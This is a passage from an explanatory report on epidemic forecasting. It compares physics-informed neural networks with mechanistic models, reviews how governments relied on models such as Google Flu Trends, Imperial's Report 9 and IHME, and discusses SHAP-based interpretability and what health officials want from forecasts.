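The choice of *w* matters when the data and the equations disagree. Suppose one week had 130 cases, but an SIR curve fitted to the surrounding weeks gives 100. If the violation were the squared distance from that curve, the network's best estimate would be (130 + 100*w*)/(1 + *w*).

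| Weight *w* | Network's estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 129.7 |
| 1 | 115 |
| 100 | 100.3 |

If the SIR equations have very little weight in the training loss, the network fits the noise in the counts, and its estimate of *S*, which nobody observes, can be almost anything. When that weight is very large, the network barely fits the counts and may even predict no infections, because an *I* of zero satisfies the equations perfectly.

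### Why a low penalty doesn't ensure a good forecast

If training enforces the equations only on past dates, the network's forecasts may not satisfy them. Enforcing them on future dates as well solves that problem, but the forecast then depends on the future value of the transmission rate, β, as in an ordinary compartmental model.

Letting β change over time also makes the penalty much weaker. Pollicott, Wang and Weiss proved that an SIR model can reproduce almost any smooth infection curve if β can vary freely. A network could therefore fit the noise in past counts and avoid the penalty by adjusting β to match. A constant β prevents this, but then the network can't fit a real change in behaviour.

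### COVID-19 in California

*Physics-informed deep learning for infectious disease forecasting* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a network of this kind on California's COVID-19 data from July 2020 to April 2022. The equations had nine state variables, but only three had data: reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths. A second, smaller network estimated β and was also trained to reproduce mobility and vaccination data. Qian and colleagues retrained the model every week, 70 times in all, and each time forecast the next four weeks.

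They compared it with the same kind of network without the equations, and with GISST, a conventional method that fits the same equations without a network. The table gives the relative weighted interval score (relative WIS) of some of the models for forecasts four weeks ahead. A score below 1 is better than the baseline.

| Model | Cases | Deaths | Hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed network | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
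| Network without equations | 1.76 | 2.28 | 1.22 |
| GISST | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1.39 |
| Recurrent network | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Transformer | 1.03 | 0.96 | 1.05 |

Adding the equations reduced the network's score by 35% to 61%. But the network without equations was a weak baseline because its only input was the date, which gives little basis for forecasting. The recurrent network and the transformer received the latest seven weeks of counts and did much better.

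Qian and colleagues say that their model consistently beat the other neural networks, but in their own figures all three types of recurrent network had a better weighted interval score (WIS) for cases four weeks ahead. At that horizon, GISST was better than their model for cases and deaths but much worse for admissions, so neither way of using the equations was clearly better.

The physics-informed network's scores probably overstate its performance, too. Its forecast ranges were based on the errors of all 70 forecasts, including later errors that a live forecaster could not have known. Qian and colleagues also chose the network's settings by comparing forecast accuracy, apparently on the same weeks.

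The learned β didn't follow the trend in a rough reference series that Qian and colleagues derived from the CDC's categories of community transmission. With six of the nine state variables unobserved, many versions of β could fit the data about equally well. Two other formulas for β gave almost the same forecast accuracy but didn't follow the trend either. Giving the network one to six reference values during training helped β follow it.

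For measles, one of the missing variables, the number of susceptible people, can be estimated with TSIR. Madden and colleagues combined these estimates with a physics-informed network, which improved both its forecasts and its parameter values. Given the number of susceptible people, the network can no longer fit the same growth with a higher β and fewer susceptible people. TSIR's estimates depend on nearly every child catching measles, so for COVID-19 an antibody survey would have to replace them.

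### SIR-INN and seasonal influenza

Many physics-informed networks need retraining every time new data arrive. In *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rama, Santin and colleagues (2025) avoid this with SIR-INN, a small network of about 1,200 weights that takes β, γ and the date as inputs. They trained it once, on exact SIR curves for 1,068 combinations of β and γ.

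SIR-INN is a neural emulator of the SIR model. To make a forecast, it uses an algorithm called Markov chain Monte Carlo to search for values of β, γ and the epidemic's starting date that make the network's curve fit the latest five weeks of data. The algorithm keeps 1,000 plausible sets of values, and the spread of their curves gives the forecast's range.

Retraining SIR-INN with penalty weights from 0.01 to 100 made little difference, as expected, because its training data came from the SIR equations and so agreed with the penalty. In the earlier example, if the count and the SIR curve had both been 100, any weight would have given an estimate of 100.

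On four-week forecasts of influenza-like illness in Italy, SIR-INN's WIS was 14% lower than the baseline's in 2023–24 and 20% lower in 2024–25. Its 90% intervals were too narrow, containing only 39% of outcomes in the first season and 58% in the second. In a retrospective comparison with eight models from Influcast, Italy's forecast hub, its relative WIS for 2023–24 was 0.98. Four of the eight did better, and the best, a mechanistic model, scored 0.54. The comparison is only approximate because the hub's scores also included regional forecasts.

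The results were also sensitive to the population size used for the training curves, which should hardly matter. When Rama and colleagues raised it from one million to ten million, WIS improved from 1.63 to 1.40 in the first season but worsened from 1.36 to 1.68 in the second. The second-season change removed nearly all of SIR-INN's lead over the baseline, which scored 1.71, though they call the differences minor.

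One experiment tested what the network itself contributed by replacing it with an ordinary equation solver and keeping the rest of the method the same. For 2024–25, the network had a better WIS than the solver (1.36 compared with 1.49), but their average errors were almost identical and more of the outcomes fell inside the solver's 90% intervals. A perfect emulator would give the same forecasts as the solver, apart from randomness in the search, so the network's better WIS is not evidence that it learned something the SIR model lacks. The network's clearest advantage was speed, as it took 249 seconds compared with 444 for the solver. That saves about three minutes with a simple SIR model but could save far more with a slow simulator.

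### The November 2026 comparison

*A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison of the two so far. It extends SIR-INN to an SEIR model with deaths and 16 age groups, and compares the extended network with a stochastic simulation of nearly the same model.

Both models used the same contact patterns between age groups, latent period (3.7 days) and infectious period (2.5 days). Each estimated R0 and, for real data, the average delay before a death was reported. Neither received information about lockdowns or people's movements.

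The network had about 50,000 weights and learned from solutions of the equations for 1,089 combinations of R0 and reporting delay. A penalty weight of 100 balanced two parts of the loss that were on different scales. Rama and colleagues then fitted the network's inputs to the data by Markov chain Monte Carlo. They fitted the mechanistic model by simulating outbreaks with many parameter values, keeping the closest matches to the data, and repeating the process with stricter limits each time.

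They tested both on two simulated epidemics, with R0 values of 1.5 and 2, and on weekly COVID-19 deaths in London from February to July 2020. The scores cover forecasts one to four weeks ahead.

| Test | Relative WIS, network | Relative WIS, mechanistic | 90% coverage, network | 90% coverage, mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, R0 of 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 55% | 100% |
| Simulated, R0 of 2 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 32% | 100% |
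| London deaths | 2.63 | 3.88 | 39% | 44% |

Both models were far better than the baseline on the simulated epidemics, and the mechanistic model was somewhat more accurate than the other. This was an easy test because the simulated data came from the same equations that both models used.

The network's ranges were much too narrow, partly because its fitting method assumed too little noise. It assumed Poisson noise, which typically varies by about 100 around an expected 10,000 infections, but the noise the researchers added would vary by about 1,000. The network's curves are also deterministic, so its ranges reflect only uncertainty about the parameters, while the mechanistic model also includes chance in who infects whom.

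In London, repeating the latest weekly count was far more accurate than either model. During the rise and around the peak, both models predicted about twice the actual number of deaths one week ahead, and four to seven times as many three or four weeks ahead. Both assumed a constant R0 while people were changing their behaviour and Britain was entering a lockdown, a mistake that following the equations more closely could not have corrected.

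The network's errors were smaller than the mechanistic model's. Rama and colleagues suggest that the network may have been flexible enough to follow an epidemic that departed from the equations. That seems unlikely, because they trained it on exact solutions of those equations and never adjusted its weights to London's data, so it could only produce curves close to those solutions.

Differences in setup are a more likely explanation. The mechanistic model delayed every death report by the same number of days, whereas the network's equations spread the delays out, so some reports came quickly and others very late. Spreading them out tends to flatten the predicted wave and slow its decline, and the network's forecasts did rise less and fall more slowly than the mechanistic model's. The two models also used different measures of fit, and the network kept the best of 100 fitting runs.

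Rama and colleagues also tried fitting both models to only the latest five weeks of data, weighted equally. The network's relative WIS improved to 2.21 and its 90% coverage rose to 62%, while the mechanistic model's WIS hardly changed. Both models still did much worse than the baseline.

#### Parameter recovery and computing cost

With the full record of each simulated epidemic, the network's central estimates of R0 were within 0.1% and 1.1% of the true values, and the mechanistic model's were within 1% and 2%. However, the network's uncertainty intervals were too narrow, and when R0 was 2 its 90% interval missed the true value. Both models were given the correct latent and infectious periods, so the test doesn't show that either can solve the usual identifiability problem.

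London's true R0 is unknown, but the two models differed on when the epidemic began to shrink. The mechanistic model's central estimate of Rt first fell below 1 with data up to March 29, and the network's first did so with data up to April 19. During those three weeks, officials checking whether the lockdown was working could have reached different conclusions depending on which model they used.

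By July 19, both models gave an R0 of about 1.6 and an Rt of about 0.7. Since Rt is R0 times the share of people still susceptible, these estimates imply that about 55% of Londoners had been infected, far more than antibody surveys found at the time. Both models held R0 constant and left out the lockdown, so they could reproduce the fall in deaths only through a shortage of susceptible people. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the estimates were right.

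The comparison can't show which model needs less computing, because the two ran on different servers and used different fitting methods. The network needs training only once, but each weekly forecast then takes 100 fitting runs of 10,000 steps, or a million steps in total. SIR-INN's test against an equation solver is a better guide to how much computing the network could save.

### Training on simulated outbreaks

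Developers can also teach a network about transmission without a penalty term. They run a mechanistic model many times with different settings, add flaws like those in real surveillance data, and train an ordinary neural forecaster on the results. *Mantis* (Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues, 2025) used over 400 million simulated days of outbreaks.

The mix of simulations sets the network's assumptions about what usually happens. Suppose 1,000 simulated outbreaks began much like the current one, and infections kept rising in 700 of them. A well-trained network would then give a further rise a probability of about 70%. If the developers had simulated more outbreaks with effective lockdowns, the network would give a lower probability for the same early counts.

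*Reservoir* describes the simulator behind Mantis. The simulator's current dataset has 500,000 outbreaks and a billion simulated days, in populations from 5,000 to 40 million. They include outbreaks of diseases that spread between people, through carriers such as mosquitoes, or through the environment. For each outbreak, the dataset contains both the true number of infections and the delayed, incomplete reports a health agency would see.

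The simulator can also include school closures or reduced contact after infections pass a threshold, so a network can learn that rapid growth often leads to a response. This partly addresses the worry that networks trained on simulations will ignore changes in behaviour, although the developers still decide how people respond. By default, the simulator discards outbreaks that die out almost immediately, so a network trained on the rest may overestimate the chance that a handful of cases will grow into an epidemic.

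*Reservoir* reports that Mantis was highly accurate on 16 real diseases, and a newer version of the *Mantis* paper compares the model with 78 other forecasting models. The model's developers ran these tests, so a full season in a forecast hub would be stronger evidence.

Other work also suggests that epidemic structure can help on unfamiliar data. CAPE, the model in *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes*, learns typical compartmental patterns and combines them to suit each disease. Even without training on the target data, it had lower errors than the models it was compared with, including general pretrained time-series models.

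Success on simulated data alone means much less. *Deep Learning for Disease Outbreak Prediction* (2025) tested early-warning networks, and every network scored almost perfectly when its training and test outbreaks came from the same simulated dataset. On real influenza data, the network trained on two different simulated datasets did best, which the researchers attribute partly to the greater variety of its training data. Influpaint, the flu model based on image generation, did best with some real data in its training set, so simulations may be more useful for supplementing surveillance data than for replacing it.

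### What each approach takes from the two kinds of model

| Approach | From the mechanistic model | From the neural network | Use of real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed network fitted to one outbreak, as in California | Equations that limit the curve | A flexible curve and a changing β | Training the network |
| Physics-informed emulator, such as SIR-INN | The shape of every curve | Fast calculation | Estimating β, γ and the starting date |
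| Network trained on simulated outbreaks, such as Mantis | The training examples | A general rule for turning recent counts into a forecast | Input for each forecast |

The differences matter if an official wants to know what closing schools would do. With either kind of physics-informed network, a modeller can lower the estimated transmission rate, β, and recalculate the epidemic, as with any compartmental model. A network like Mantis forecasts from counts alone and has no β to lower, although developers could use Reservoir's simulations to train a network that compares outbreaks with and without interventions.

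## What happened when governments relied on epidemic models?

Epidemic models have misled their users several times since 2008, usually because people's behaviour changed, an assumption didn't hold or the predicted range was too narrow. The cause was rarely that nobody could see how a model worked, but secrecy did make two of the models harder to check. Google never published the search terms behind its flu estimates, and Imperial College London did not at first release the code behind its projections of COVID-19 deaths.

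### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate, from searches, the share of American doctor visits that involved influenza-like illness. The CDC's figures took about two weeks to appear, while Google could count searches almost immediately. Flu Trends estimated current illness, so it was a nowcast rather than a forecast.

Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from CDC and kept 45 terms that rose and fell with doctor visits. They then estimated *P*, the share of visits for influenza-like illness, from *Q*, the share of searches that used those terms:

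$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=a+b\,\ln\frac{Q}{1-Q}$$

This is an ordinary regression with one input and two fitted numbers, *a* and *b*, not a deep neural network. When both shares are small and *b* is 1, *P* is nearly proportional to *Q*, so doubling the number of flu searches roughly doubles the estimated number of doctor visits, whether the extra searchers are ill or only worried.

With so many search terms and so few data points, some terms were bound to match the flu data by chance. Several that matched well were about high-school basketball, which is played during flu season. The engineers removed those terms, but others that tracked winter rather than flu probably remained. In 2009 a new influenza virus spread outside the usual season, and Flu Trends missed it.

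Google revised the model that year, but from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In the winter of 2012–13 they reached more than double the CDC's figure. The model's average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from the CDC's delayed reports and 0.23 for the two combined.

Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause of the two years of overestimates than alarming news stories. The stories were commonly said to have made healthy people search for flu, but they can't account for errors that lasted so long. Google reported in 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as fever. Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase in flu, which is a clear case of distribution shift.

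Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, who measured these errors, write in *Twitter* (2014), a reply to other researchers, that the problems are not inherent in big data. The low error of the combined estimate supports this view.

Google kept the 45 search terms behind Flu Trends secret, so outsiders couldn't tell which ones had stopped tracking the disease. But secrecy didn't cause the errors. Google's engineers knew the terms, and anyone could compare the estimates with CDC's reports. One week's error helped predict the next week's, so a routine correction would have removed much of the problem. CDC kept its own surveillance running throughout, so officials never had to depend on Flu Trends. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

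### Report 9 and its code

On March 16, 2020, a team at Imperial College London published *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), whose projections became the best known of the COVID-19 pandemic. The team used an agent-based model that it had adapted from one for pandemic influenza. The model simulated people meeting at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. In the main scenarios, R0 was 2.4 and 0.9% of infected people died.

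The table shows some of the results for Great Britain, which had about 5,000 intensive-care beds even after emergency expansion. In the last three rows, general distancing and any school closures start when weekly intensive-care cases exceed 60 and stop when they fall to 15.

| Scenario | Deaths | Intensive-care beds needed at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | 180,000 |
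| Case isolation, household quarantine, distancing for over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Case isolation, household quarantine, distancing for everyone | 85,000 | 11,000 |
| Case isolation, distancing for everyone, schools and universities closed | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| All of these except separate rules for over-70s | 8,700 | 1,200 |

The first row was a scenario that Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely, though newspapers often quoted it as a prediction. The lower actual death toll is therefore not evidence that the model was wrong.

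Readers could check the size of that number without the code. With an R0 of 2.4, the final-size formula for the SIR model gives 88% of people infected. If 0.9% of those infected die, a population of 65 million would have about 515,000 deaths. The close match is partly luck, since only 81% of people were infected in the simulation. But anyone who accepted the values for R0 and the death rate should have expected roughly half a million deaths.

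British officials had already seen similar numbers. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* finds that all four UK governments knew of a reasonable worst case in which up to 80% of people would catch the disease. They still failed to act urgently enough, and the Inquiry calls February 2020 a lost month.

Ferguson and colleagues explain that they had ruled out the milder strategy (second row) only in the previous few days, because data from Italy and the UK had doubled the expected need for intensive care and the National Health Service had become more certain about how many patients it could take. Even if the model had overstated the need for beds fourfold, that strategy would still have required at least twice as many as the country had.

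The government introduced advisory restrictions on the day of the report and a mandatory lockdown a week later. According to the University of Cambridge, people have cited the model as one of the main reasons for the lockdown. But the model's influence was indirect. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, says he had no meetings or discussions with ministers during the pandemic. Ministers received scientific advice mainly through a committee called SAGE, which gave them a consensus view from several disciplines.

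#### The dispute over the code

Imperial's delay in releasing the code made critics suspicious, and they also criticized the code's quality. Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020) reports that software engineers called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess".

Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, then ran a rewritten version of the program independently. Most of his numbers were within 5% of those in Report 9. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* attributes the differences partly to chance, because Eglen averaged ten simulations while Report 9 used one. His check shows that the program produces the reported results from the stated assumptions, but not that the assumptions were right, because he did not review the epidemiology.

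The assumptions mattered far more than the bugs. Letting 19 of the most influential of the model's 940 inputs vary within plausible ranges nearly doubles the average number of deaths in the last row of the table, and leaves a small chance of five or six times as many. The most influential inputs include how much distancing reduces contacts and how soon people with symptoms isolate. A programmer can't find the true values of these inputs by reading the code. Report 9 included results for several values of R0 but no probability range for deaths. Such a range would probably have helped ministers more than an earlier release of the code.

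#### Would an earlier lockdown have saved 23,000 lives?

A related dispute began after the Inquiry reported in November 2025. The Inquiry found that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after March 16 would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000 (Civil Service World, *Covid Inquiry*). That number came from modelling by Ferguson's team. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of treating speculative modelling as historical fact.

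The estimate of how many lives an earlier lockdown would have saved is less certain than a count of actual deaths, because it depends on a model of how fast infections were growing in the week before lockdown. If infections were doubling every three and a half days, a lockdown one week earlier would have started with a quarter as many infections and prevented roughly three quarters of the later ones. If the advisory restrictions had already slowed the doubling time to seven days, it would have started with half as many and prevented roughly half of the later ones. An earlier lockdown would have saved lives in either case.

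### IHME's fitted curve

Ten days after Report 9, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published projections for the United States. Its first model contained no infections and no susceptible people. It fitted a curve to the total number of deaths *D* in each place:

$$D(t)=\frac{p}{2}\Big[1+\operatorname{erf}\big(k(t-t_0)\big)\Big]$$

Here *p* is the final death toll, *t*<sub>0</sub> is the day when daily deaths peak, *k* sets how quickly they rise and fall, and erf is a standard S-shaped function. Daily deaths then follow a bell curve, with as many deaths after the peak as before it. If 30,000 people have died by the peak, the final toll has to be 60,000.

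That shape fit Wuhan, where a very strict lockdown brought deaths down quickly, but American deaths fell much more slowly. IHME first projected about 81,000 American deaths by early August, then in early April lowered the projection to about 60,000. The country passed 60,000 deaths before the end of April and 100,000 before the end of May. In early May, IHME added a transmission model and raised its projection to about 134,000.

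In late March, White House officials cited both IHME's projections and Report 9's figure of 2.2 million American deaths. IHME's bell-curve model was by far the easier of the two to understand. Any reader with some mathematics could see from the published formula that it forced deaths to fall as fast as they had risen. Officials used it anyway, perhaps because few of them asked what would happen if deaths fell more slowly.

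### The end of US case forecasts

In August 2020, CDC began posting forecasts of COVID-19 cases from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble. The forecasts appeared on government websites and in situation updates, and were expected to give more warning than forecasts of admissions or deaths.

The forecast ranges were unreliable during surges, when officials most needed them. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, fewer than half of the outcomes for states and territories fell inside the ensemble's 95% range, even one week ahead. After similar failures in later surges, CDC stopped posting the forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, case numbers in most places fell outside the 95% range at every horizon.

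*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) later evaluated 9.7 million of the hub's forecasts. Only seven models beat the baseline for states, and 11 of 22 did for the whole country. Most teams predicted too few cases when the epidemic was growing and too many when it was shrinking. Nearly all the models left out changes in behaviour during the forecast period. Of the three that included them, only one beat the baseline both for states and for the country.

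Cases were also harder to forecast because routine surveillance has no early signal for them as good as the one a rise in cases can provide for deaths. Home testing added to the difficulty by changing which infections appeared in the official count.

LNQ-ens1 was the most accurate entry by most measures and one of the hardest to explain. It combined three machine-learned models using weights that its team chose by hand each week. Its 95% ranges captured at least 90% of outcomes for counties, states and the country. Lopez and colleagues could not determine whether its success came from one of the models, the data or the choice of weights. The team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so LNQ-ens1 was not tested on the Delta or Omicron waves.

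Opacity didn't cause the failures, and CDC could detect them without understanding any of the models, by comparing the forecast ranges with reported cases. CDC had evidence of the problem in November 2020 but kept posting forecasts for another 13 months. The ranges contained the reported cases more often between surges, which may have been a reason to wait, but forecasts were least useful in those weeks. CDC seems to have been right to stop, and probably should have stopped sooner.

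### CDC's 2025–26 outlook

CDC also publishes a general outlook for each winter to help officials prepare. For 2025–26, it combined expert judgement with the two COVID-19 scenarios that overestimated the winter peak. The table compares CDC's August 2025 expectations with peak weekly hospital admissions per 100,000 people.

| | 2024–25 peak | Expected change | 2025–26 peak | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
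| All three diseases together | 19.5 | Within 20% | 16.6 | −15% |
| COVID-19 | 4.2 | Within 20%, or higher | 2.0 | −52% |
| RSV | 3.9 | Within 20% | 3.0 | −23% |

Influenza, the third disease, peaked at 13.3 in late December. CDC rated the flu season moderate, as it had expected. It also counted the RSV peak as consistent with the outlook by describing the fall in that peak as approximately 20%, though the fall was 23% by its own figures.

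The combined forecast was right partly because the target was easy to hit, so this one success is weak evidence of skill. With a 20% margin, the total could fall by 3.9, almost as much as COVID-19's entire peak the winter before, and the forecast would still count as correct. It could therefore be right despite a large error on one disease. Forecasting roughly the same peak as the year before is also close to what a simple baseline would predict.

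The timing of each disease matters to anyone planning for only part of a hospital. RSV usually peaks in December or January, but this time it peaked in late February. A children's ward that had arranged extra staff for the usual weeks would have had them too early, even though the combined forecast was correct.

Part of the COVID-19 error was hard to avoid in August because the summer wave, which may have left many people immune, didn't peak until early September. CDC had that information by December but still expected a COVID-19 peak similar to the previous winter's. It had explained the assumptions behind its scenarios, so a lack of transparency doesn't explain the mistake. The outlook's practical value is unclear because CDC's evaluation doesn't report what hospitals or health departments did with it.

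### Were mechanistic models trusted more?

These episodes provide little evidence that officials trusted a model more because it represented transmission. The White House used a mechanistic simulation and a fitted curve in the same week. British governments had a worst-case scenario much like Report 9's for weeks before acting on it. CDC's published case forecasts came from an ensemble of many kinds of model.

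Report 9 had other advantages. Ferguson had served on the British government's scientific advisory group for every infectious-disease emergency since 2001, and his centre had been a formal partner of the national public health agency since 2014. By mid-March 2020, about 80 people there were working on COVID-19. Officials might well have listened to the same team if it had used a different method. Report 9 also gave ministers the comparison of policies they needed, which IHME's first curve and ordinary case forecasts could not provide.

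The mechanistic model deserved considerable trust for that comparison because the milder strategy would have required far more beds than were available. Its exact death counts deserved much less. Mechanistic models are also not necessarily more accurate than neural networks in short-term forecasts. The models that beat the baseline in forecasting cases, both for states and for the country, included a compartmental model from Columbia University and a deep-learning model from Microsoft.

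Officials also need staff who can question a model. The second volume of the Inquiry's report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), quotes Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser. He wanted a permanent structure that included people who understood science and data well enough to absorb the evidence and see its implications. Such people could have asked IHME about its symmetrical curve, or Imperial about the range around its death counts.

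This matters most for scenarios such as those in Report 9. Once Britain locked down, officials could not test the no-lockdown scenarios against what happened, so they had to judge those scenarios by their assumptions.

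## Does an interpretable model give officials better grounds to act?

An interpretable model gives officials better grounds to act if they or their advisers use it to find a wrong assumption. An explanation that merely accompanies a forecast is worth much less. In experiments, explanations have sometimes improved people's decisions, but some have only made people more confident or more willing to follow wrong advice. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with officials who use epidemic forecasts.

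Interpretability is the degree to which a person can see why a model makes its forecast. The term covers parameters with a plain meaning, such as Rt, and models whose structure is simple enough to follow. It also covers post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the forecast.

### One surge, explained in several ways

Suppose a region had 80 influenza admissions last week and 120 this week, and a model forecasts 180 for next week.

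A renewal model could produce this forecast with an Rt of 1.5 if it assumes that each case leads to new cases exactly a week later. An official can work out from this Rt that transmission has to fall by a third to stop the growth.

A short formula could produce the same forecast. It might start with this week's 120 admissions, add the rise since last week (40), and add 20 if more than a fifth of flu tests are positive. The official can check this sum herself and see that the formula leaves out school holidays. If schools are about to close, she might reasonably expect fewer than 180 admissions.

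A neural network has no Rt or short formula to show an official, but its developers can publish SHAP scores, which divide a forecast among the model's inputs. If the network is a transformer, they can also publish its attention weights, which show how heavily it weighted each past week. *Towards Improved XAI-Based Epidemiological Research into the Next Potential Pandemic*, a review of explainable AI in epidemiology, found that SHAP-based methods were the most common.

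| What the official sees | What she learns about the 180 | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Rt of 1.5 | How far transmission has to fall to stop the growth | Whether the counts and the assumed one-week gap are right |
| A formula with three terms | How the model reached 180, and what it left out | Whether closing schools would help |
| SHAP scores | Which inputs raised the forecast above its average | What would happen if somebody changed those inputs |
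| Attention weights | Which past weeks the network drew on most | Whether those weeks raised or lowered the forecast |

Attention weights can be especially uninformative. In an image recognition example from Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a map of the areas a network focused on looked essentially the same whether it was meant to explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". Similarly, a heavy weight on last January's data could support a forecast of either a rise or a fall.

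### How SHAP divides up a forecast

SHAP comes from game theory, where the same calculation divides a team's winnings among its players. *Explainable machine learning framework for foodborne disease outbreak prediction*, a case study from Saudi Arabia, uses it to explain predicted outbreaks. The score of input *j* is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{j\})-f(S)\big]$$

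where *N* is the set of all inputs and *f*(*S*) is the model's average forecast when only the inputs in *S* are known. The bracket measures how much the forecast changes when input *j* becomes known as well. The fraction averages that change over every order in which the inputs could become known.

Suppose the network has only two inputs, this week's admissions and the share of flu tests that are positive.

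| Inputs known | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| Admissions only | 150 |
| Positive tests only | 120 |
| Both | 180 |

Admissions add 50 to the forecast if they are known first and 60 if they are known second, so their score is the average, 55. Positive tests add 20 if they are known first and 30 if they are known second, so their score is 25. The two scores add up to 80, the difference between the average forecast of 100 and this week's forecast of 180.

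The arithmetic is exact, but the result depends on how the software fills in an unknown input. Suppose another network doesn't use the tests. It forecasts 180 when admissions are high and 20 when they are low, and both happen equally often. In past data, the share of positive tests was high in the same weeks as admissions. If the software fills in unknown admissions from weeks with similar test results, the tests are as informative as the admissions, and each input gets a score of 40 when admissions are high. The official would conclude that the tests contributed half of the increase, although the network never used them. If the software fills in admissions from all past weeks instead, the tests correctly get a score of zero.

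Even correct SHAP scores show how much each input influenced a forecast, not what causes the disease. *Meeting Global Health Needs via Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Charles, 2025) presents a dashboard that displays these scores next to each forecast. For campylobacteriosis, a bacterial gut infection, in one German state, past case counts ranked first, but global health spending and the value of cattle exports also ranked high. The paper warns that this ranking doesn't show that cattle exports cause the disease, but then suggests that adjusting farming activity, including the cattle trade, could reduce it. A busy official could probably also mistake a high score for evidence of a cause.

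The dashboard also shows that an explanation reveals little about accuracy. Developers can calculate SHAP scores for both boosted trees and neural networks. In Charles's tests, the 95% ranges from one set of boosted trees contained 94% of outcomes, while those from the three deep-learning models contained about 8%. An official who chose between them from the SHAP charts could easily have picked a model whose ranges almost always missed the outcome.

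Plausible scores are weak evidence for a similar reason. *A stacked ensemble model with NNLS-based weighting for influenza forecasting* reports that forecasts for Anhui Province in China depended mainly on the previous week's cases and the share of tests positive for influenza A, with weather less important. The researchers say this pattern increases confidence in the model's logic. A model that ranked wind speed first would have been worrying, but a baseline that repeats last week's count would also produce plausible scores, because it depends entirely on last week's cases.

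### What health officials ask for

People who worked on COVID-19 policy mention the modellers at least as often as the model when they describe what made them trust a forecast. For *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 143 people with experience in 46 countries and interviewed 13. The table shows the share who said each factor gave them confidence in a forecast.

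| Country income (respondents) | Knowing the modellers' earlier work | Direct contact with the modellers | Clearly stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (25) | 76% | 68% | 72% |
| Upper-middle (12) | 75% | 92% | 83% |
| Lower-middle (35) | 63% | 54% | 34% |
| Low (13) | 62% | 46% | 23% |

Transparent assumptions mattered to 68% of respondents in high-income countries and 38% in low-income ones. In lower-middle-income countries, 60% wanted to know how accurate earlier forecasts had been.

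These figures probably overstate the importance of personal contact, because Christen and colleagues recruited many respondents through modellers' networks. The groups are also small, and the results don't separate neural forecasts from mechanistic ones. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that officials mainly want to understand how the model works.

An interpretable parameter is useful only to people who understand it. More than 80% of respondents in high-income and upper-middle-income countries valued the reproduction number, but those in low-income countries rarely mentioned it and most often wanted the projected effect of an intervention. In lower-middle-income countries, 26% of respondents said they hadn't understood the modelling method. One interviewee explained that many decisions are yes or no, such as whether to order more tests. Another said decision-makers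 wanted to know whether things would get twice as bad, get half as bad or stay about the same.

American officials gave similar answers in a spring 2023 survey of state and territorial health agencies, reported in *Supporting Health Department Decision Makers with Disease Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics* (Poulin and Taylor, 2024). Of 28 jurisdictions, 19 used disease forecasts. One respondent complained that the estimates varied too much and relied on many assumptions, and wanted to compare past predictions with what had happened. Others asked for training, a list of the model's inputs and limitations, and recommended actions.

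Crouch, Allen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 state and local health staff in Montana, Utah and Washington for *Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling*. Some distrusted models because they were unfamiliar with them, and some because the predictions had been wrong. One state employee thought that policymakers distrusted forecasts mostly from unfamiliarity, but that the distrust was justified because COVID-19 forecasts still weren't very good. Better explanations could help with unfamiliarity, but they can't make a forecast more accurate and shouldn't persuade anybody to trust an inaccurate one.

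Several staff also said that forecasts didn't suit small rural counties, which have too few cases for a reliable local estimate. Some wanted scenario models to leave out measures that their agency had no power to introduce, such as mask rules.

Nixon, Truelove and Gardner (2026), in *Data generation and modeling during COVID-19*, surveyed 112 Americans who had produced or used data and models in the pandemic response. The most serious problem was the quality and availability of data. Nixon and colleagues also describe a loss of trust when public models disagreed and nobody had clearly explained the models' assumptions. More than half of the users who had worked directly with researchers said the collaboration had affected their decisions. Talking to a researcher has an advantage over reading a chart of SHAP scores, because an official can ask what would happen if an assumption were wrong.

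### Do explanations improve decisions?

An experiment can test whether what people say they want in interviews helps them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports an early series of experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same inputs and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula.

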